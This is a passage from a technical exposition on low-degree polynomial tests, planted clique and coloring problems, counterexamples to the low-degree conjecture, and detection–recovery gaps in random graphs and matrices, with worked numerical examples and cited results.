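Let f be a polynomial in the entries of an instance, such as the entries W_ij of a graph, which are 1 for an edge and −1 for a missing edge. Its degree is the largest number of entries multiplied together in one term. The low-degree advantage is

A_D = max |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| / √Var_Q[f],

where f ranges over all polynomials of degree at most D. It is the largest gap between the planted and random averages that such a polynomial can produce, in standard deviations of the random model.

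For graphs with edge probability 1/2, there is a simple formula. As with planted cliques, every polynomial is a constant plus a weighted sum of signed patterns, which are products of the entries W_ij over a set S of vertex pairs. In random graphs these products have variance 1, and products over different sets are uncorrelated. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best weight for each product is its planted average m_S, which gives

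A_D² = Σ m_S², summed over all sets of 1 to D pairs.

If each vertex joins the planted clique with probability s/n, then m_S = (s/n)ᵛ, where v is the number of vertices in S. For s = 30 and n = 10,000, single pairs contribute 0.0041 to A_D², two-edge paths 0.0004 and triangles 0.0001. Edge counting alone gives an advantage of 0.064, and other small patterns add little. Without a limit on the degree, the sum equals E_Q[L²] − 1, which the second moment method uses.

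An edge count is a polynomial of degree 1, a triangle count has degree 3, and in general the count of a small subgraph has degree equal to the subgraph's number of edges. Polynomials can also approximate eigenvalues, which are not polynomials themselves. The sum of the k-th powers of all eigenvalues of W is the trace of Wᵏ, a polynomial of degree k. With a planted clique of 200 vertices, one eigenvalue is about 250 and the other 9,999 lie roughly between −200 and 200. At k = 42, 250ᵏ exceeds 10,000 × 200ᵏ, so the outlying eigenvalue dominates the sum. The power k needed for this grows like log n. Kothari, Vempala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Planted Coloring Easier than Planted Clique?*, therefore call a problem low-degree hard if polynomials fail up to some degree that grows faster than log n.

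They distinguish two kinds of success:

- In strong separation, the two averages differ by far more than the standard deviation in either model, so a cutoff between them is almost always right. A bounded advantage rules this out.
- In weak separation, they differ by at least a fixed fraction of the larger standard deviation, which is enough to beat guessing. An advantage that tends to zero rules out this as well.

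Kothari and colleagues divide E_P[f] by √E_Q[f²] without subtracting the random average. This replaces A_D with √(1 + A_D²), so weak separation is ruled out when their value tends to 1.

A large advantage does not prove that detection is possible. Suppose a generator planted a clique of 5,000 vertices in one graph out of 1,000 and left the others unchanged. The average number of edges would rise by 1.8 standard deviations, even though 99.9% of the graphs would still be ordinary random ones.

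*Spectral Planting and the Hardness of Refuting Cuts, Colorability, and Communities* (Bandeira, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proves that for sparse colorings the advantage stays bounded at every average degree below (q − 1)², for polynomials of any degree that grows more slowly than n/log n. With five colors, this covers the whole gap between slow tests and known fast ones, which runs from an average degree of 13.23 to 16. The advantage does not tend to zero there, since at an average degree of 14 triangle counts alone separate the models by 1.3 standard deviations. Bandeira and colleagues treat polynomial degree as a guide to running time, so they take the bound as evidence that an almost perfect test would need nearly exponential time.

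### Removing the traces of a planted clique

For cliques, the optimality of edge counting follows from the planted clique conjecture itself. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, measure a test by twice the difference between how often it answers "planted" on planted and on random graphs, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. They assume that for cliques of n^(1/2−α) vertices, with any fixed α > 0, no polynomial-time test scores above 1/4. From this they derive that no polynomial-time test scores more than about

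s²/(√π·n).

The rule "planted if more than half of all pairs have an edge" reaches this bound. For s = 30 and n = 10,000 the score is 0.051, because the rule answers "planted" for 50% of random graphs and 52.5% of planted ones. (The theorem concerns the limit of large n, so these figures are only an illustration.)

The proof turns a slightly better test for small cliques into a good test for larger ones by shrinking the larger cliques. The shrinking procedure keeps each vertex with probability p, leaves the edges between kept vertices unchanged, and redraws all other edges at random. A random graph stays random, while a clique of s vertices shrinks to about ps vertices. Averaged over many runs, the product of the entries over a pattern with v vertices is multiplied by pᵛ. With p = 1/10, the product for a single edge is divided by 100, and the product for a ten-vertex pattern is divided by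 ten billion.

Now suppose that an efficient test for the small cliques beats the low-degree advantage by 10%. The part of the test that a polynomial of degree d can express accounts for at most the low-degree advantage, so the rest of the test must supply the extra 10%. The rest contains only patterns with more than d edges, and therefore more than √d vertices.

The next step is to average this remainder over many shrunken copies of a graph. If the graph is random, averaging reduces the spread to at most p^√d times its original size. If the graph contains a larger clique, the shrunken copies contain small cliques, so the expected result is unchanged. Since p is a negative power of n, a large enough constant d makes the signal much larger than the noise. The last and most technical step shows that the signal does not come from a few exceptional planted graphs. The averaged test then detects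 the larger cliques well enough to contradict the assumption.

In cryptography, even an advantage of order s²/n may be too large. Nagda and Raghavendra therefore change the distribution of planted graphs:

1. Plant a clique in the ordinary way.
2. Accept the graph with a probability that depends on its small patterns, and otherwise start again.
3. Shrink the clique with the procedure from the proof.

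The second step corrects the excess of edges by rejecting some graphs. For s = 30, planting raises the average edge count by about 0.06 standard deviations. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a graph's edge count exceeds the random average. Accepting graphs with probability proportional to 1 − 0.06z cancels nearly all of the increase. The full method corrects all patterns with up to d edges at once. Suitable acceptance probabilities exist because the low-degree advantage was already small, and the generator can find them by convex optimization. It rejects only a small fraction of the graphs. The clique may still affect larger patterns, but the third step makes these effects negligible.

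Every graph from the new distribution contains a clique of at least n^(1/2−α) vertices. If the planted clique conjecture holds, then for any constant D chosen in advance, every polynomial-time test has an advantage of less than n^(−D). Generating a graph takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with D.

### Placing a coloring inside the spectrum

Planting can also be detectable because it pushes an eigenvalue outside the range for random graphs. The planted clique of 150 vertices would contribute an eigenvalue of 150 on its own, but its interaction with the rest of the graph raises this to 217, above the random limit of 200. Bandeira and colleagues avoid this effect for colorings of regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same degree c.

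They divide the vertices into q equal color classes and connect them so that every vertex has exactly c/(q − 1) neighbors of each other color. For c = 120 and q = 7, that means 20 neighbors of each of the other six colors. To see what this does to the eigenvalues, give every vertex of one color the value 6 and all other vertices the value −1:

- A vertex of the chosen color has 120 neighbors with value −1. Their sum is −120, which is −20 times its own value of 6.
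- Any other vertex has 20 neighbors with value 6 and 100 with value −1. Their sum is 20, which is −20 times its own value of −1.

The coloring is therefore an exact eigenvector with eigenvalue −20. Every 120-regular graph has the eigenvalue 120, and the other eigenvalues of a random 120-regular graph lie between about −21.8 and 21.8, so −20 does not stand out. The other eigenvectors are orthogonal to the coloring, so it does not disturb them. In ordinary planting, the number of neighbors of each color varies from vertex to vertex, and a calculation like the one for cliques gives an eigenvalue of about −26, which is outside that range.

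Ordinary planting in a regular graph stays hidden from known efficient tests when q > 1 + √(c − 1). Spectral planting should stay hidden when

q > 1 + c/(2√(c − 1)).

For large c, this is about half as many colors. The construction also requires q − 1 to divide c, which sometimes removes the benefit:

| Degree | Colors a typical random graph needs | Fewest colors hidden by ordinary planting | Spectral threshold | Fewest colors hidden by spectral planting |
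|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 18 | 11 | 6.03 | 11 |
| 120 | at least 21 | 12 | 6.50 | 7 |

At degree 100, the formula would allow seven colors, but the number of colors minus one must divide the degree, and 6 does not divide 100. Six colors meet this condition but produce an eigenvalue of −20, just outside a range that ends at −19.9. The next possible number is 11, but ordinary planting also hides a coloring with 11 colors.

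The eigenvectors of the exact version take only a few different values, and an efficient algorithm can recognize them at any degree. Bandeira and colleagues therefore rewire a small fraction of the edges by repeatedly picking two edges and swapping their endpoints. This leaves a near-coloring, in which a few edges join vertices of the same color.

The evidence that efficient tests cannot distinguish the rewired graphs from random ones is indirect. With seven colors, the uniform fixed point of belief propagation stays stable up to a degree of about 143, compared with 37 for ordinary planting. A family of convex programs that compare local statistics of the graph also fails to distinguish them up to the same threshold. The low-degree calculation covers only a related problem with Gaussian matrices.

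If the conjecture based on this evidence is correct, it limits how well efficient algorithms can refute colorability. By Hoffman's bound, a 120-regular graph with smallest eigenvalue −21.8 needs at least seven colors. A typical random 120-regular graph needs at least 21, but under the conjecture no efficient algorithm could certify that it is far from having a 7-coloring.

For graphs of low degree, the divisibility conditions can make the method useless. To plant a large cut in a 3-regular graph, one would give each vertex one neighbor on its own side and two on the other. The planted cut would contain two thirds of the edges, but typical random 3-regular graphs already have cuts containing more than 88%.

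### Quiet plantings that nobody can write down

Kothari and colleagues study how few colors a coloring can use and still stay hidden in a dense graph with edge probability 1/2. They compare three plantings, and the second and third each remove the trace that exposed the one before. For graphs with a million vertices, the table shows how strongly the most revealing pattern count separates planted graphs from random ones, in standard deviations of the random model. Random graphs of this size and density need more than 30,000 colors.

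| Planting | Revealing count | 20,000 colors | 10,000 colors | 5,000 colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Edges | 35 | 71 | 141 |
| Corrected edge density | Signed triangles | 1.0 | 4.1 | 16 |
| Independent sets and near-cliques | Signed 4-cycles | 0.09 | 0.7 | 5.7 |

Ordinary planting removes all edges within each color class, which lowers the edge count. The second method adds enough edges between classes to make up for this. But three vertices of the same color still have no edges among them, so the product of their three entries W_ij is −1. Summing these products over all triples of vertices detects the planting when q is well below n^(3/4).

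The third method gives each vertex two random labels from 1 to q. Vertices with the same first label get no edge, so the first label is a valid coloring. Among the other pairs, those with the same second label always get an edge, and the rest get one with probability 1/2. Each second label produces a near-clique, whose triangles contribute +1 and largely cancel the contribution of the color classes. In a cycle of four vertices, the product is +1 for both near-cliques and color classes, so their contributions add up and make the planting detectable when q is well below n^(2/3). Above that, low-degree polynomials cannot even weakly separate the models.

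A polynomial refutes q-colorability if it is at least 1 on every q-colorable graph and the average of its square under Q tends to zero. If its value on a graph is below 1, that graph has no q-coloring. Polynomials that approximate the largest eigenvalue refute q-colorability for q up to c√n, for any constant c < 1/2. For q between √n and n^(2/3), no low-degree refutation or explicit quiet planting is known.

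Kothari and colleagues prove that at least one of the two must exist. Their proof uses a game in which one player picks a polynomial f of degree at most D with E_Q[f²] ≤ 1, the other picks a q-colorable graph G, and the first player receives f(G). The best refutation corresponds to the largest payoff that the first player can guarantee against every q-colorable graph. The second player may also pick the graph at random, and any distribution over q-colorable graphs is a way of planting. The best planting is the distribution that minimizes the largest average payoff the first player can get.

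By von Neumann's min-max theorem, the two optimal payoffs are equal. If low-degree refutation fails, the payoff stays bounded for infinitely many n, and some distribution on q-colorable graphs has bounded low-degree advantage. A corresponding theorem links weak separation to an advantage that tends to zero. The argument uses nothing specific to coloring.

This proof doesn't show how to construct the distribution, and sampling from it could take exponential time, so it doesn't help someone who wants to generate instances. Other lower bounds suggest that refutation remains hard down to about √n colors, so Kothari and colleagues expect a quiet planting to exist with that few colors too. For a million vertices, that would be about 1,000 colors, compared with 10,000 for the best explicit method.

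An explicit construction has closed a similar gap for independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edges between them. In a sparse graph with edge probability p, an ordinary planted independent set can be detected from its missing edges once it has more than about √n/p^(1/4) vertices. *Improved Certificates for Independence Number in Semirandom Hypergraphs* (Kothari, Louis and colleagues, 2026) constructs a planting that low-degree polynomials cannot detect at sizes almost up to √(n/p) vertices, where efficient refutation begins. With a million vertices and p = 1%, these two sizes are about 3,200 and 10,000 vertices.

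### From polynomials to all efficient tests

These results about polynomials are theorems, but extending them to all efficient tests requires a further assumption. In 2018 Hopkins proposed one, now called the low-degree conjecture. In its standard form for graphs, it has three conditions:

- the null model includes each edge independently with probability 1/2;
- relabeling the vertices does not change the planted distribution;
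- the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to degree (log n)^(1+ε) for some ε > 0.

The conjecture is that if one then redraws any fixed fraction of the planted graph's edges at random, no polynomial-time test is almost always right.

This still allows one-sided tests, such as an efficient test that recognizes a tenth of the planted instances and almost never mistakes a random instance for a planted one. Li (2025), in *Algorithmic contiguity from low-degree conjecture and applications in correlated random graphs*, rules out such tests when the advantage is bounded, assuming a strengthened version of the conjecture. No efficient test can then be almost always right on random instances and also right on a fixed fraction of planted ones.

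Li calls this algorithmic contiguity. Unlike ordinary contiguity, it covers only events that an efficient algorithm can check, and it runs in one direction, from random to planted instances. For 5-coloring at an average degree of 14, exhaustive search rules out ordinary contiguity, but algorithmic contiguity could still hold. If it does, a triangle count would still have its limited advantage over guessing, but no efficient test could identify even a small fixed fraction of planted graphs without wrongly flagging a fixed fraction of random ones.

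### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

The conjecture includes noise to exclude Gaussian elimination. For random linear equations modulo 2, elimination detects a planted solution even though the low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to a degree proportional to n.

Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, showed why symmetry also matters. An error-correcting code turns a message into a longer string from which a decoder can recover the message even after some bits change. In suitable codes, any small set of bits from a random codeword looks uniformly random, so low-degree polynomials detect nothing. But an efficient decoder can distinguish a noisy codeword from a random string. The decoder needs the original position of each bit, and relabeling the vertices hides those positions.

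But relabeling turned out not to be enough. In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) hide a polynomial over a finite field in a graph. The graph has about log n special vertices, and every other vertex's edges to them encode, in binary, a point and the polynomial's value at that point. Any moderately large set of these values looks random, and the low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to a degree close to n.

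A test can try every ordered choice of the special vertices. For the correct choice, a decoding algorithm recovers the polynomial even though noise has corrupted most of the values. This takes n^(O(log n)) steps, whereas a general version of the conjecture, which matches higher degrees with longer running times, predicted nearly exponential time. The test does not contradict the polynomial-time version, because n^(O(log n)) is still more than polynomial.

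Buhai and colleagues also constructed random matrices whose largest eigenvalue distinguishes the two models even though the low-degree advantage tends to zero. This was surprising because low-degree polynomials usually approximate such spectral tests well. However, the entries of the null matrix are not independent, so the conjecture does not cover this example.

*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the polynomial-time version too. The construction gives every vertex i a vector v_i of bits, chosen so that no small set of these vectors is linearly dependent. The value of B(v_i, v_j), where B is a random bilinear function modulo 2, then determines whether vertices i and j have an edge. Because small sets of vectors are independent, small sets of edges are distributed exactly like fair coin flips. The advantage is zero up to degrees of order (log n)²,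 and adjusting the construction extends this to any higher fixed power of log n.

The vectors have a hidden regularity, because their entries are low-degree polynomials in only about log n bits per vertex. The test exploits this as follows:

1. Choose a small group of anchor vertices and a larger group of other vertices.
2. For each vertex in the larger group, list its edges to the anchors as a column of zeros and ones.
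3. Extend each column with the products of small sets of its entries.
4. Compute the rank of the resulting matrix modulo 2 by Gaussian elimination.

In a random graph, the columns are almost always linearly independent. In a planted graph, the products are again polynomials of fairly low degree in about log n bits, so the columns lie in a smaller space and the rank is lower. If the noise is a small enough constant, enough columns are free of noise to keep the rank low. The test takes about n² steps, no more than reading the graph. Gaussian elimination therefore works on these graphs despite the noise, although the noise condition was meant to exclude it.

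These counterexamples do not provide a fast test for planted cliques or colorings. Those that meet the conjecture's conditions depend on algebraic structure that their designers built in, and nobody has found anything similar in the standard problems. In *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, written before Mao's result, Li (2026) still considers low-degree bounds highly valuable for predicting which problems are hard. Such a prediction now needs a separate reason to believe that the problem has no usable algebraic structure. The same applies to algorithmic contiguity, which Li derived from the conjecture. Nagda and Raghavendra's results are unaffected because they assume only that planted cliques are hard to detect.

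Mao concludes that a correct general conjecture would need an additional condition. One known condition is that every rearrangement of the entries, not just every relabeling of the vertices, leaves the planted distribution unchanged. Under this condition, if the low-degree advantage tends to zero up to a high enough degree, even a test with unlimited time fails once there is noise. But planted cliques do not meet this condition, since arbitrarily rearranging a graph's edges would break up the clique.

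## When a planted structure can be detected but not located

The known efficient methods for detecting a planted clique and for finding it both begin to work when the clique has about √n vertices. But when the planted signal is weaker and covers more of the instance, a sum over the whole instance can reveal the planting even though nobody knows an efficient way to locate it. Researchers call this a detection–recovery gap.

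### A faint block in a large matrix

The simplest example is the planted submatrix problem. In the null model, the instance is a symmetric n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1. In the planted model, each row belongs to a hidden set with probability ρ, and entries whose row and column are both in the set have mean λ instead of 0. These entries form a block with about s = ρn rows. We write λ = n^(−a) and ρ = n^(−b), so the signal weakens as a grows and the block shrinks as b grows.

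Suppose that n is 1,000,000 and a = b = 0.3. The block then has about 15,800 rows, and λ is 0.016. How well the block shows depends on which entries one adds up:

- **All entries, counting each symmetric pair once.** The block adds λs²/2, or about 2 million, to a total with a standard deviation of n/√2, or about 707,000. The shift is 2.8 standard deviations, so a test with a cutoff halfway is right about 92% of the time.
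- **The entries of one row.** A row of the block gains λs ≈ 251, compared with a standard deviation of √n = 1,000. The shift is only a quarter of a standard deviation.
- **The largest eigenvalue.** The block has an eigenvalue of 251 on its own. As with cliques, it would have to exceed √n = 1,000 to stand out from the eigenvalues of the noise.

The total combines the small shifts of all 15,800 affected rows, whereas each row sum contains only one. But rearranging the rows and columns doesn't change the total, so it gives no information about where the block is. If we picked the 15,800 rows with the largest sums, only about 460 would belong to the block, compared with 250 for a random choice.

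In general, the total shifts by n^(1−a−2b)/√2 standard deviations, and a row sum shifts by n^(1/2−a−b). The table shows when each task becomes possible for large n.

| Task | Condition | Left side at a = b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection from the total | a + 2b < 1 | 0.9 |
| Recovery by known efficient methods | 2a + 2b < 1 | 1.2 |
| Recovery with unlimited time | 2a + b < 1 | 0.9 |

For a planted clique, the signal per entry does not shrink with n, so a = 0. The first two conditions then both become b < 1/2, so there is no gap. There is a gap when a is positive and the block has more than √n rows.

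The last condition is weaker than the second because someone who knew most of the block could ignore the other columns. A row sum over the block's columns alone has a shift of 251 and a standard deviation of only 126. An exhaustive search can use this, but only once n reaches about 10¹⁷. At n = 1,000,000, the sum of the planted block is 178 standard deviations above average, while the largest sum among all blocks of this size in pure noise could reach about 400.

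The best known algorithms in the hard range take about exp(n^(2a)) steps, according to Li. A rough calculation explains this figure. With m known members, summing each row over only those m columns gives a shift of λm and a standard deviation of √m. The two are equal at m = 1/λ² = n^(2a), or about 4,000 in the example. There are more than 10^11,000 ways to choose 4,000 rows from a million.

### Dense subgraphs

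In the planted dense subgraph problem, two of s randomly chosen vertices have an edge with probability p₁, and all other pairs have one with a lower probability p₀. The thresholds are the same as for the submatrix, with

λ = (p₁ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)).

For example, take a graph with a million vertices and edge probability 0.5, and raise the probability to 0.54 among 8,000 of them. This makes λ = 0.08 and adds about 1.28 million edges, or 3.6 standard deviations of the total edge count. Each vertex in the dense part gains 320 neighbors on average, which is only 0.64 standard deviations of its degree, and the eigenvalue of 640 is again below 1,000.

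In this example, the obstacle to recovering the planted set is computational even at n = 1,000,000. In a random graph of this size, almost certainly no set of 8,000 vertices has an edge density above about 52.7%. An exhaustive search would therefore find the planted set, at least approximately, by its density of 54%.

Bresler and Jiang (2023), in *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique*, attribute a conjecture about this gap to Chen and Xu. It states that, for planted sets with many more than √n vertices, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the planted set exactly if λ²s²/n is smaller than 1 by a factor of some fixed positive power of n.

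### Many cliques at once

Kothari and colleagues show that planting more cliques can make their presence easy to detect without making them easier to find. In a graph with 10,000 vertices and edge probability 1/2, planting a clique of 40 vertices adds 390 edges on average, or 0.11 standard deviations of the total edge count. Planting 125 disjoint cliques of this size, which cover half the vertices, adds about 48,750 edges, or 13.8 standard deviations.

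To show that finding the cliques is still hard, suppose an efficient algorithm could recover all 125. We could then use it to detect a single planted clique in a smaller graph:

1. Take a graph with 5,040 vertices that may or may not contain a planted clique of 40.
2. Add 4,960 new vertices in 124 cliques of 40, and draw all other new edges at random.
3. Run the recovery algorithm, and answer "planted" if it finds 125 disjoint cliques of 40, one of them entirely among the original vertices.

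If the smaller graph contains a planted clique, the enlarged graph has exactly the distribution for which the algorithm works. If not, the original vertices almost certainly contain no clique of that size. Even someone who knew the other 124 cliques would therefore face an ordinary planted clique problem. Under the planted clique conjecture, exact recovery of many cliques stays hard for cliques of up to about √n vertices, as long as they leave a fixed fraction of the graph's vertices uncovered. When the cliques are larger than √(n log n), an algorithm can identify their vertices by degree and sort them into cliques by counting common neighbors.

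This reduction does not work when the cliques cover the whole graph, which is the planted coloring problem with edges and non-edges exchanged. There, Kothari and colleagues compare graphs made of q cliques with graphs made of q + 1. An algorithm that could recover the cliques would distinguish the two, because a graph built from q + 1 cliques almost never splits into q cliques. But low-degree polynomials cannot tell them apart when q is larger than √n by a factor of any fixed positive power of n. With 10,000 vertices, the average edge counts for 250 and 251 cliques differ by 0.11 standard deviations.

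### The choice of null model

Comparing planted graphs with graphs made of q + 1 cliques is legitimate because recovery has no null model. A recovery algorithm only has to work on planted instances, while a test also has to be right about random ones. The size of the detection–recovery gap therefore depends on the null model one chooses for the test, which is why Kothari and colleagues call the gap "arguably somewhat artificial".

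We can offset the extra edges in the earlier dense set of 8,000 vertices by raising the edge probability in the null model from 0.5 to 0.50000256. The edge count then no longer distinguishes the models, but degrees still vary slightly more in the planted graph than in the random one. The variance of the degrees separates the models by about 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 3.6 for the edge count before the correction.

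A calculation like the one for signed patterns in the clique problem shows how far such corrections can go. A pattern with v vertices and e edges has a planted average of order sᵛ·λᵉ and a standard deviation of order n^(v/2). If s = n^β, the pattern detects the planting when

β > 1/2 + a·(e/v).

| Pattern | Edges per vertex | Detects planting when β exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Single edge | 1/2 | 1/2 + a/2 |
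| Path with two edges (degree variance) | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2a/3 |
| Tree with ten vertices | 9/10 | 1/2 + 9a/10 |
| Cycle | 1 | 1/2 + a |

The last value is the threshold for efficient recovery. Matching the edge density removes only the first row, and the values for larger trees approach the recovery threshold. To remove the whole gap, a null model would have to match the counts of all small trees without containing a dense subgraph. Bresler and Jiang leave constructing such a model as an open problem.

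When many cliques are planted, matching the density also makes them harder to detect, but detection is still possible. With 125 cliques of 40 vertices, signed triangles separate the models by about three standard deviations after matching, compared with 13.8 for the edge count before it.

Planted dense cycles also have a gap between detection and recovery when the planted and random graphs have the same average degree. In *Detection-Recovery Gap for Planted Dense Cycles*, Mao, Wein and Zhang (2023) place each vertex at a random point on a circle of circumference 1. Two vertices have an edge with probability p if they are at most τ/2 apart, and with a lower probability otherwise. Recovery means deciding which vertices are close together. Every vertex has the same expected degree, so counting trees doesn't help, and triangles are the simplest useful pattern.

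With fixed edge probabilities, counting triangles detects the cycle once τ is much larger than n^(−3/4), but low-degree polynomials can recover it only when τ is larger than about n^(−1/2). For n = 1,000,000, these values are about 0.00003 and 0.001. Suppose τ is 0.0003 and the edge probabilities are 3/4 for close vertices and 1/4 for others. The signed triangle count then shifts by about 42 standard deviations. One can test whether two particular vertices are close by comparing their neighbors, but being close raises the signed count of common neighbors by only 300 on average, and the standard deviation is 1,000. The triangle count combines the evidence from all of the roughly 150 million close pairs.

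For larger τ, Mao and colleagues recover the cycle by counting signed paths between two vertices. They leave open where detection and recovery become possible with unlimited time, so recovery might be impossible for any method in part of the range where efficient recovery fails.

### Low-degree polynomials that try to recover

Several kinds of evidence suggest that efficient recovery is impossible within these gaps. In *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (2020), Schramm and Wein measure the smallest average squared error that a polynomial of a given degree can achieve when estimating whether a particular row belongs to the block. Always guessing ρ gives an error of ρ(1 − ρ), so a useful polynomial must have a clearly smaller error.

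They prove that polynomials fail, even those of degree up to a small power of n, when λ is far below both 1 and 1/(ρ√n). Polynomials of degree O(log n) succeed when λ is far above the smaller of these values. For blocks with more than √n rows, this is the condition 2a + 2b < 1 from the submatrix table. The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to polynomials.

Such theorems are harder to prove than bounds on detection because recovery concerns only planted instances, where products of entries over different patterns are correlated. *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials* (2025) gives more precise bounds. Li reports that, for submatrices and dense subgraphs, these bounds match the threshold predicted for message passing, including the constant factor.

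### Turning a clique into a dense subgraph

A reduction from planted clique would apply to every polynomial-time algorithm, but it is difficult to construct for this problem. Detection and recovery are equally hard for a single clique, so the gap between them cannot come from the clique problem. Cai, Liang and Rakhlin claimed a reduction to submatrix recovery in 2017, but Kothari and colleagues found an error in it. The reduction's noise entries are pairwise independent but not jointly independent, so its output is not a true planted submatrix.

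Bresler and Jiang construct a reduction that uses the density-matched null model. They start from a slightly stronger version of the planted clique conjecture, in which the vertices come in known groups of equal size and the clique contains exactly one vertex from each. The problem should remain hard even with this hint. For any two groups, the part of the adjacency matrix between them then contains exactly one pair of clique vertices. The reduction treats each part as follows:

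1. Convert its entries to Gaussian variables, so that the entry for the clique pair has a raised mean.
2. Multiply by a fixed matrix that spreads this one strong signal thinly over many entries. The choice of entries is consistent across groups, so the raised entries together form one large block.
3. Add enough Gaussian noise to make the entries independent again.
4. Draw an edge wherever the resulting value is positive.

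The reduction turns a planted clique into a dense subgraph, and a random graph into a random graph with the matched density. An algorithm that could locate the dense subgraph would distinguish the two cases, because the random graph has no equally dense set. Matching the density makes the reduction possible because the matrix in the second step can then be centered around zero. The third step then requires less noise, so more of the signal survives.

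The reduction shows that exact recovery is hard when β is below 1/2 + 2a/3, the threshold at which the variance of the degrees begins to reveal the planting. With a = 0.3, edge counts detect the planting above β = 0.65, the reduction shows that recovery is hard below 0.7, and the conjectured hard range extends to 0.8. The submatrix example has β = 0.7, exactly on the reduction's boundary, so the theorem does not cover it.

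For refutation, Bresler and Jiang reach the full conjectured threshold of 1/2 + a. The null model is fixed, but the planted model can be any that contains a dense subgraph. They lower the edge probability between the dense set and the other vertices until all vertices have the same expected degree. In the example with 8,000 vertices, it drops from 0.5 to about 0.49968. Counting trees then doesn't help detect the planting, and only patterns with at least as many edges as vertices could. So for dense subgraphs, certifying that none exists also appears to be harder than detecting a planted one.

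### Recovery as a test that almost never gives a false alarm

Li's 2026 argument relies on the fact that successful recovery would give an unusually reliable test. Given a matrix Y, the test draws a second noise matrix Z and forms two rescaled combinations with independent noise, Y + κZ and Y − Z/κ, where κ is a small constant. It then runs the recovery algorithm on the first combination and sums the entries of the second within the block that the algorithm returns.

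If Y is pure noise, the chosen block is independent of the second matrix, so the sum is an ordinary Gaussian variable. If Y contains a planted block and recovery succeeds, the sum is far above average. The test therefore detects at least a fixed fraction of planted matrices, with a false alarm probability of only about exp(−C·λ²s²) for some constant C. In the submatrix example, λ²s² is about 63,000. A test based on the sum of all entries could not achieve such a low false alarm rate, because planting shifts that sum by only 2.8 standard deviations.

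To rule out such a lopsided test, Li hides one planted matrix among M random ones. If M times the false alarm probability is small, the test can still detect that one of the matrices is planted. But if M is much larger than the square of the low-degree advantage, low-degree polynomials have almost no advantage in the combined problem, and the low-degree conjecture then predicts that every efficient test fails. For a = b = 0.3, the square of the advantage is at most about exp(C·n^0.2) and the false alarm probability is about exp(−C·n^0.8), so many values of M satisfy both conditions.

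The argument covers the whole conjectured hard range and implies that recovery takes at least about exp(n^(2a)) steps, which matches the best known algorithms. It also suggests why detection is easier. A large advantage at some low degree can be enough to detect planting, but recovery seems to require an advantage that grows exponentially with the degree.

The proof is simple enough to apply to many other models, but its conclusion is still a prediction because it relies on the low-degree conjecture, which is false in its general form. Li acknowledges that the combined problem lacks the symmetry the original conjecture requires. The submatrix result also needs a strong version of the conjecture that ties the degree closely to the running time.

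| Result | What it rules out | Assumption | Range covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schramm and Wein | Low-degree polynomials | None | Whole conjectured range |
| Kothari and colleagues, many cliques | Polynomial-time exact recovery | Planted clique conjecture | Cliques up to about √n, with a fixed fraction of vertices uncovered |
| Bresler and Jiang | Polynomial-time exact recovery | Planted clique conjecture with known groups | β < 1/2 + 2a/3 |
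| Li | Recovery in fewer than about exp(n^(2a)) steps | Low-degree conjecture for a related problem | Whole conjectured range |

The evidence for a gap is strongest for many cliques, where the gap follows from the standard planted clique conjecture. For submatrices and dense subgraphs near the upper end of the range, the evidence comes from low-degree polynomials, either directly or through Li's argument.

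### Planted subgraphs of any shape

Two papers extend the comparison to arbitrary subgraphs planted in a graph with fixed edge probabilities. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (Elimelech and Huleihel, 2025) shows that efficient detection depends on the subgraph's number of edges and its maximum degree. Counting the graph's edges works if the subgraph has many more than n edges, and checking the graph's largest degree works if some vertex has many more than √n neighbors in the subgraph. If both numbers are far below these levels, low-degree polynomials fail.

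*Recovery of Planted Subgraphs* (Huleihel, 2026) shows that low-degree polynomials fail to recover a subgraph planted in a random graph on n vertices whenever the subgraph has far fewer than √n edges per vertex. Suppose we plant a graph with 50,000 vertices, each with 200 neighbors, in a random graph with a million vertices and edge probability 1/2. The planted graph has 5 million edges and shifts the total edge count by about seven standard deviations, so we can detect it by counting edges. But it has only 100 edges per vertex, well below √n = 1,000.

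Some planted subgraphs cannot be recovered exactly, even with unlimited time. A star with 10,000 leaves, planted in the same random graph, gives its center about 5,000 extra neighbors, or ten standard deviations, which reveals both that a star was planted and where its center is. But the center also has about 495,000 neighbors by chance, and there is no useful way to tell them from the leaves. Huleihel proves that exact recovery is impossible whenever some part of the subgraph is attached by too few edges. This applies even to a large clique with one extra edge hanging from it, because the clique may be easy to find while the extra edge is not. In such cases, asking only for approximate recovery removes much of the gap between detection and recovery.

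### Solving without detecting

In sparse coloring at low density, by contrast, planting is undetectable but finding a coloring is easy. A graph with a planted 5-coloring and an average degree of 6 is far below the condensation threshold of 13.23, so no test can reliably tell it from a random one. An algorithm can color it by first repeatedly removing any vertex with fewer than five remaining neighbors. At this density, the process almost always removes the whole graph. The algorithm then puts the vertices back in reverse order, coloring each as it returns. Each has at most four neighbors at that point, so at least one of the five colors is free.

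The resulting coloring is unrelated to the planted one, which is one of roughly 2.56ⁿ equally plausible colorings. The planted coloring therefore cannot be recovered, but anyone who only wants a valid coloring doesn't need it. By contrast, anyone who wants a subgraph denser than those that occur by chance in random graphs has to find the planted set or one that largely overlaps with it, because no other set is dense enough.

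## Instance generators with known solutions for solvers and quantum annealers

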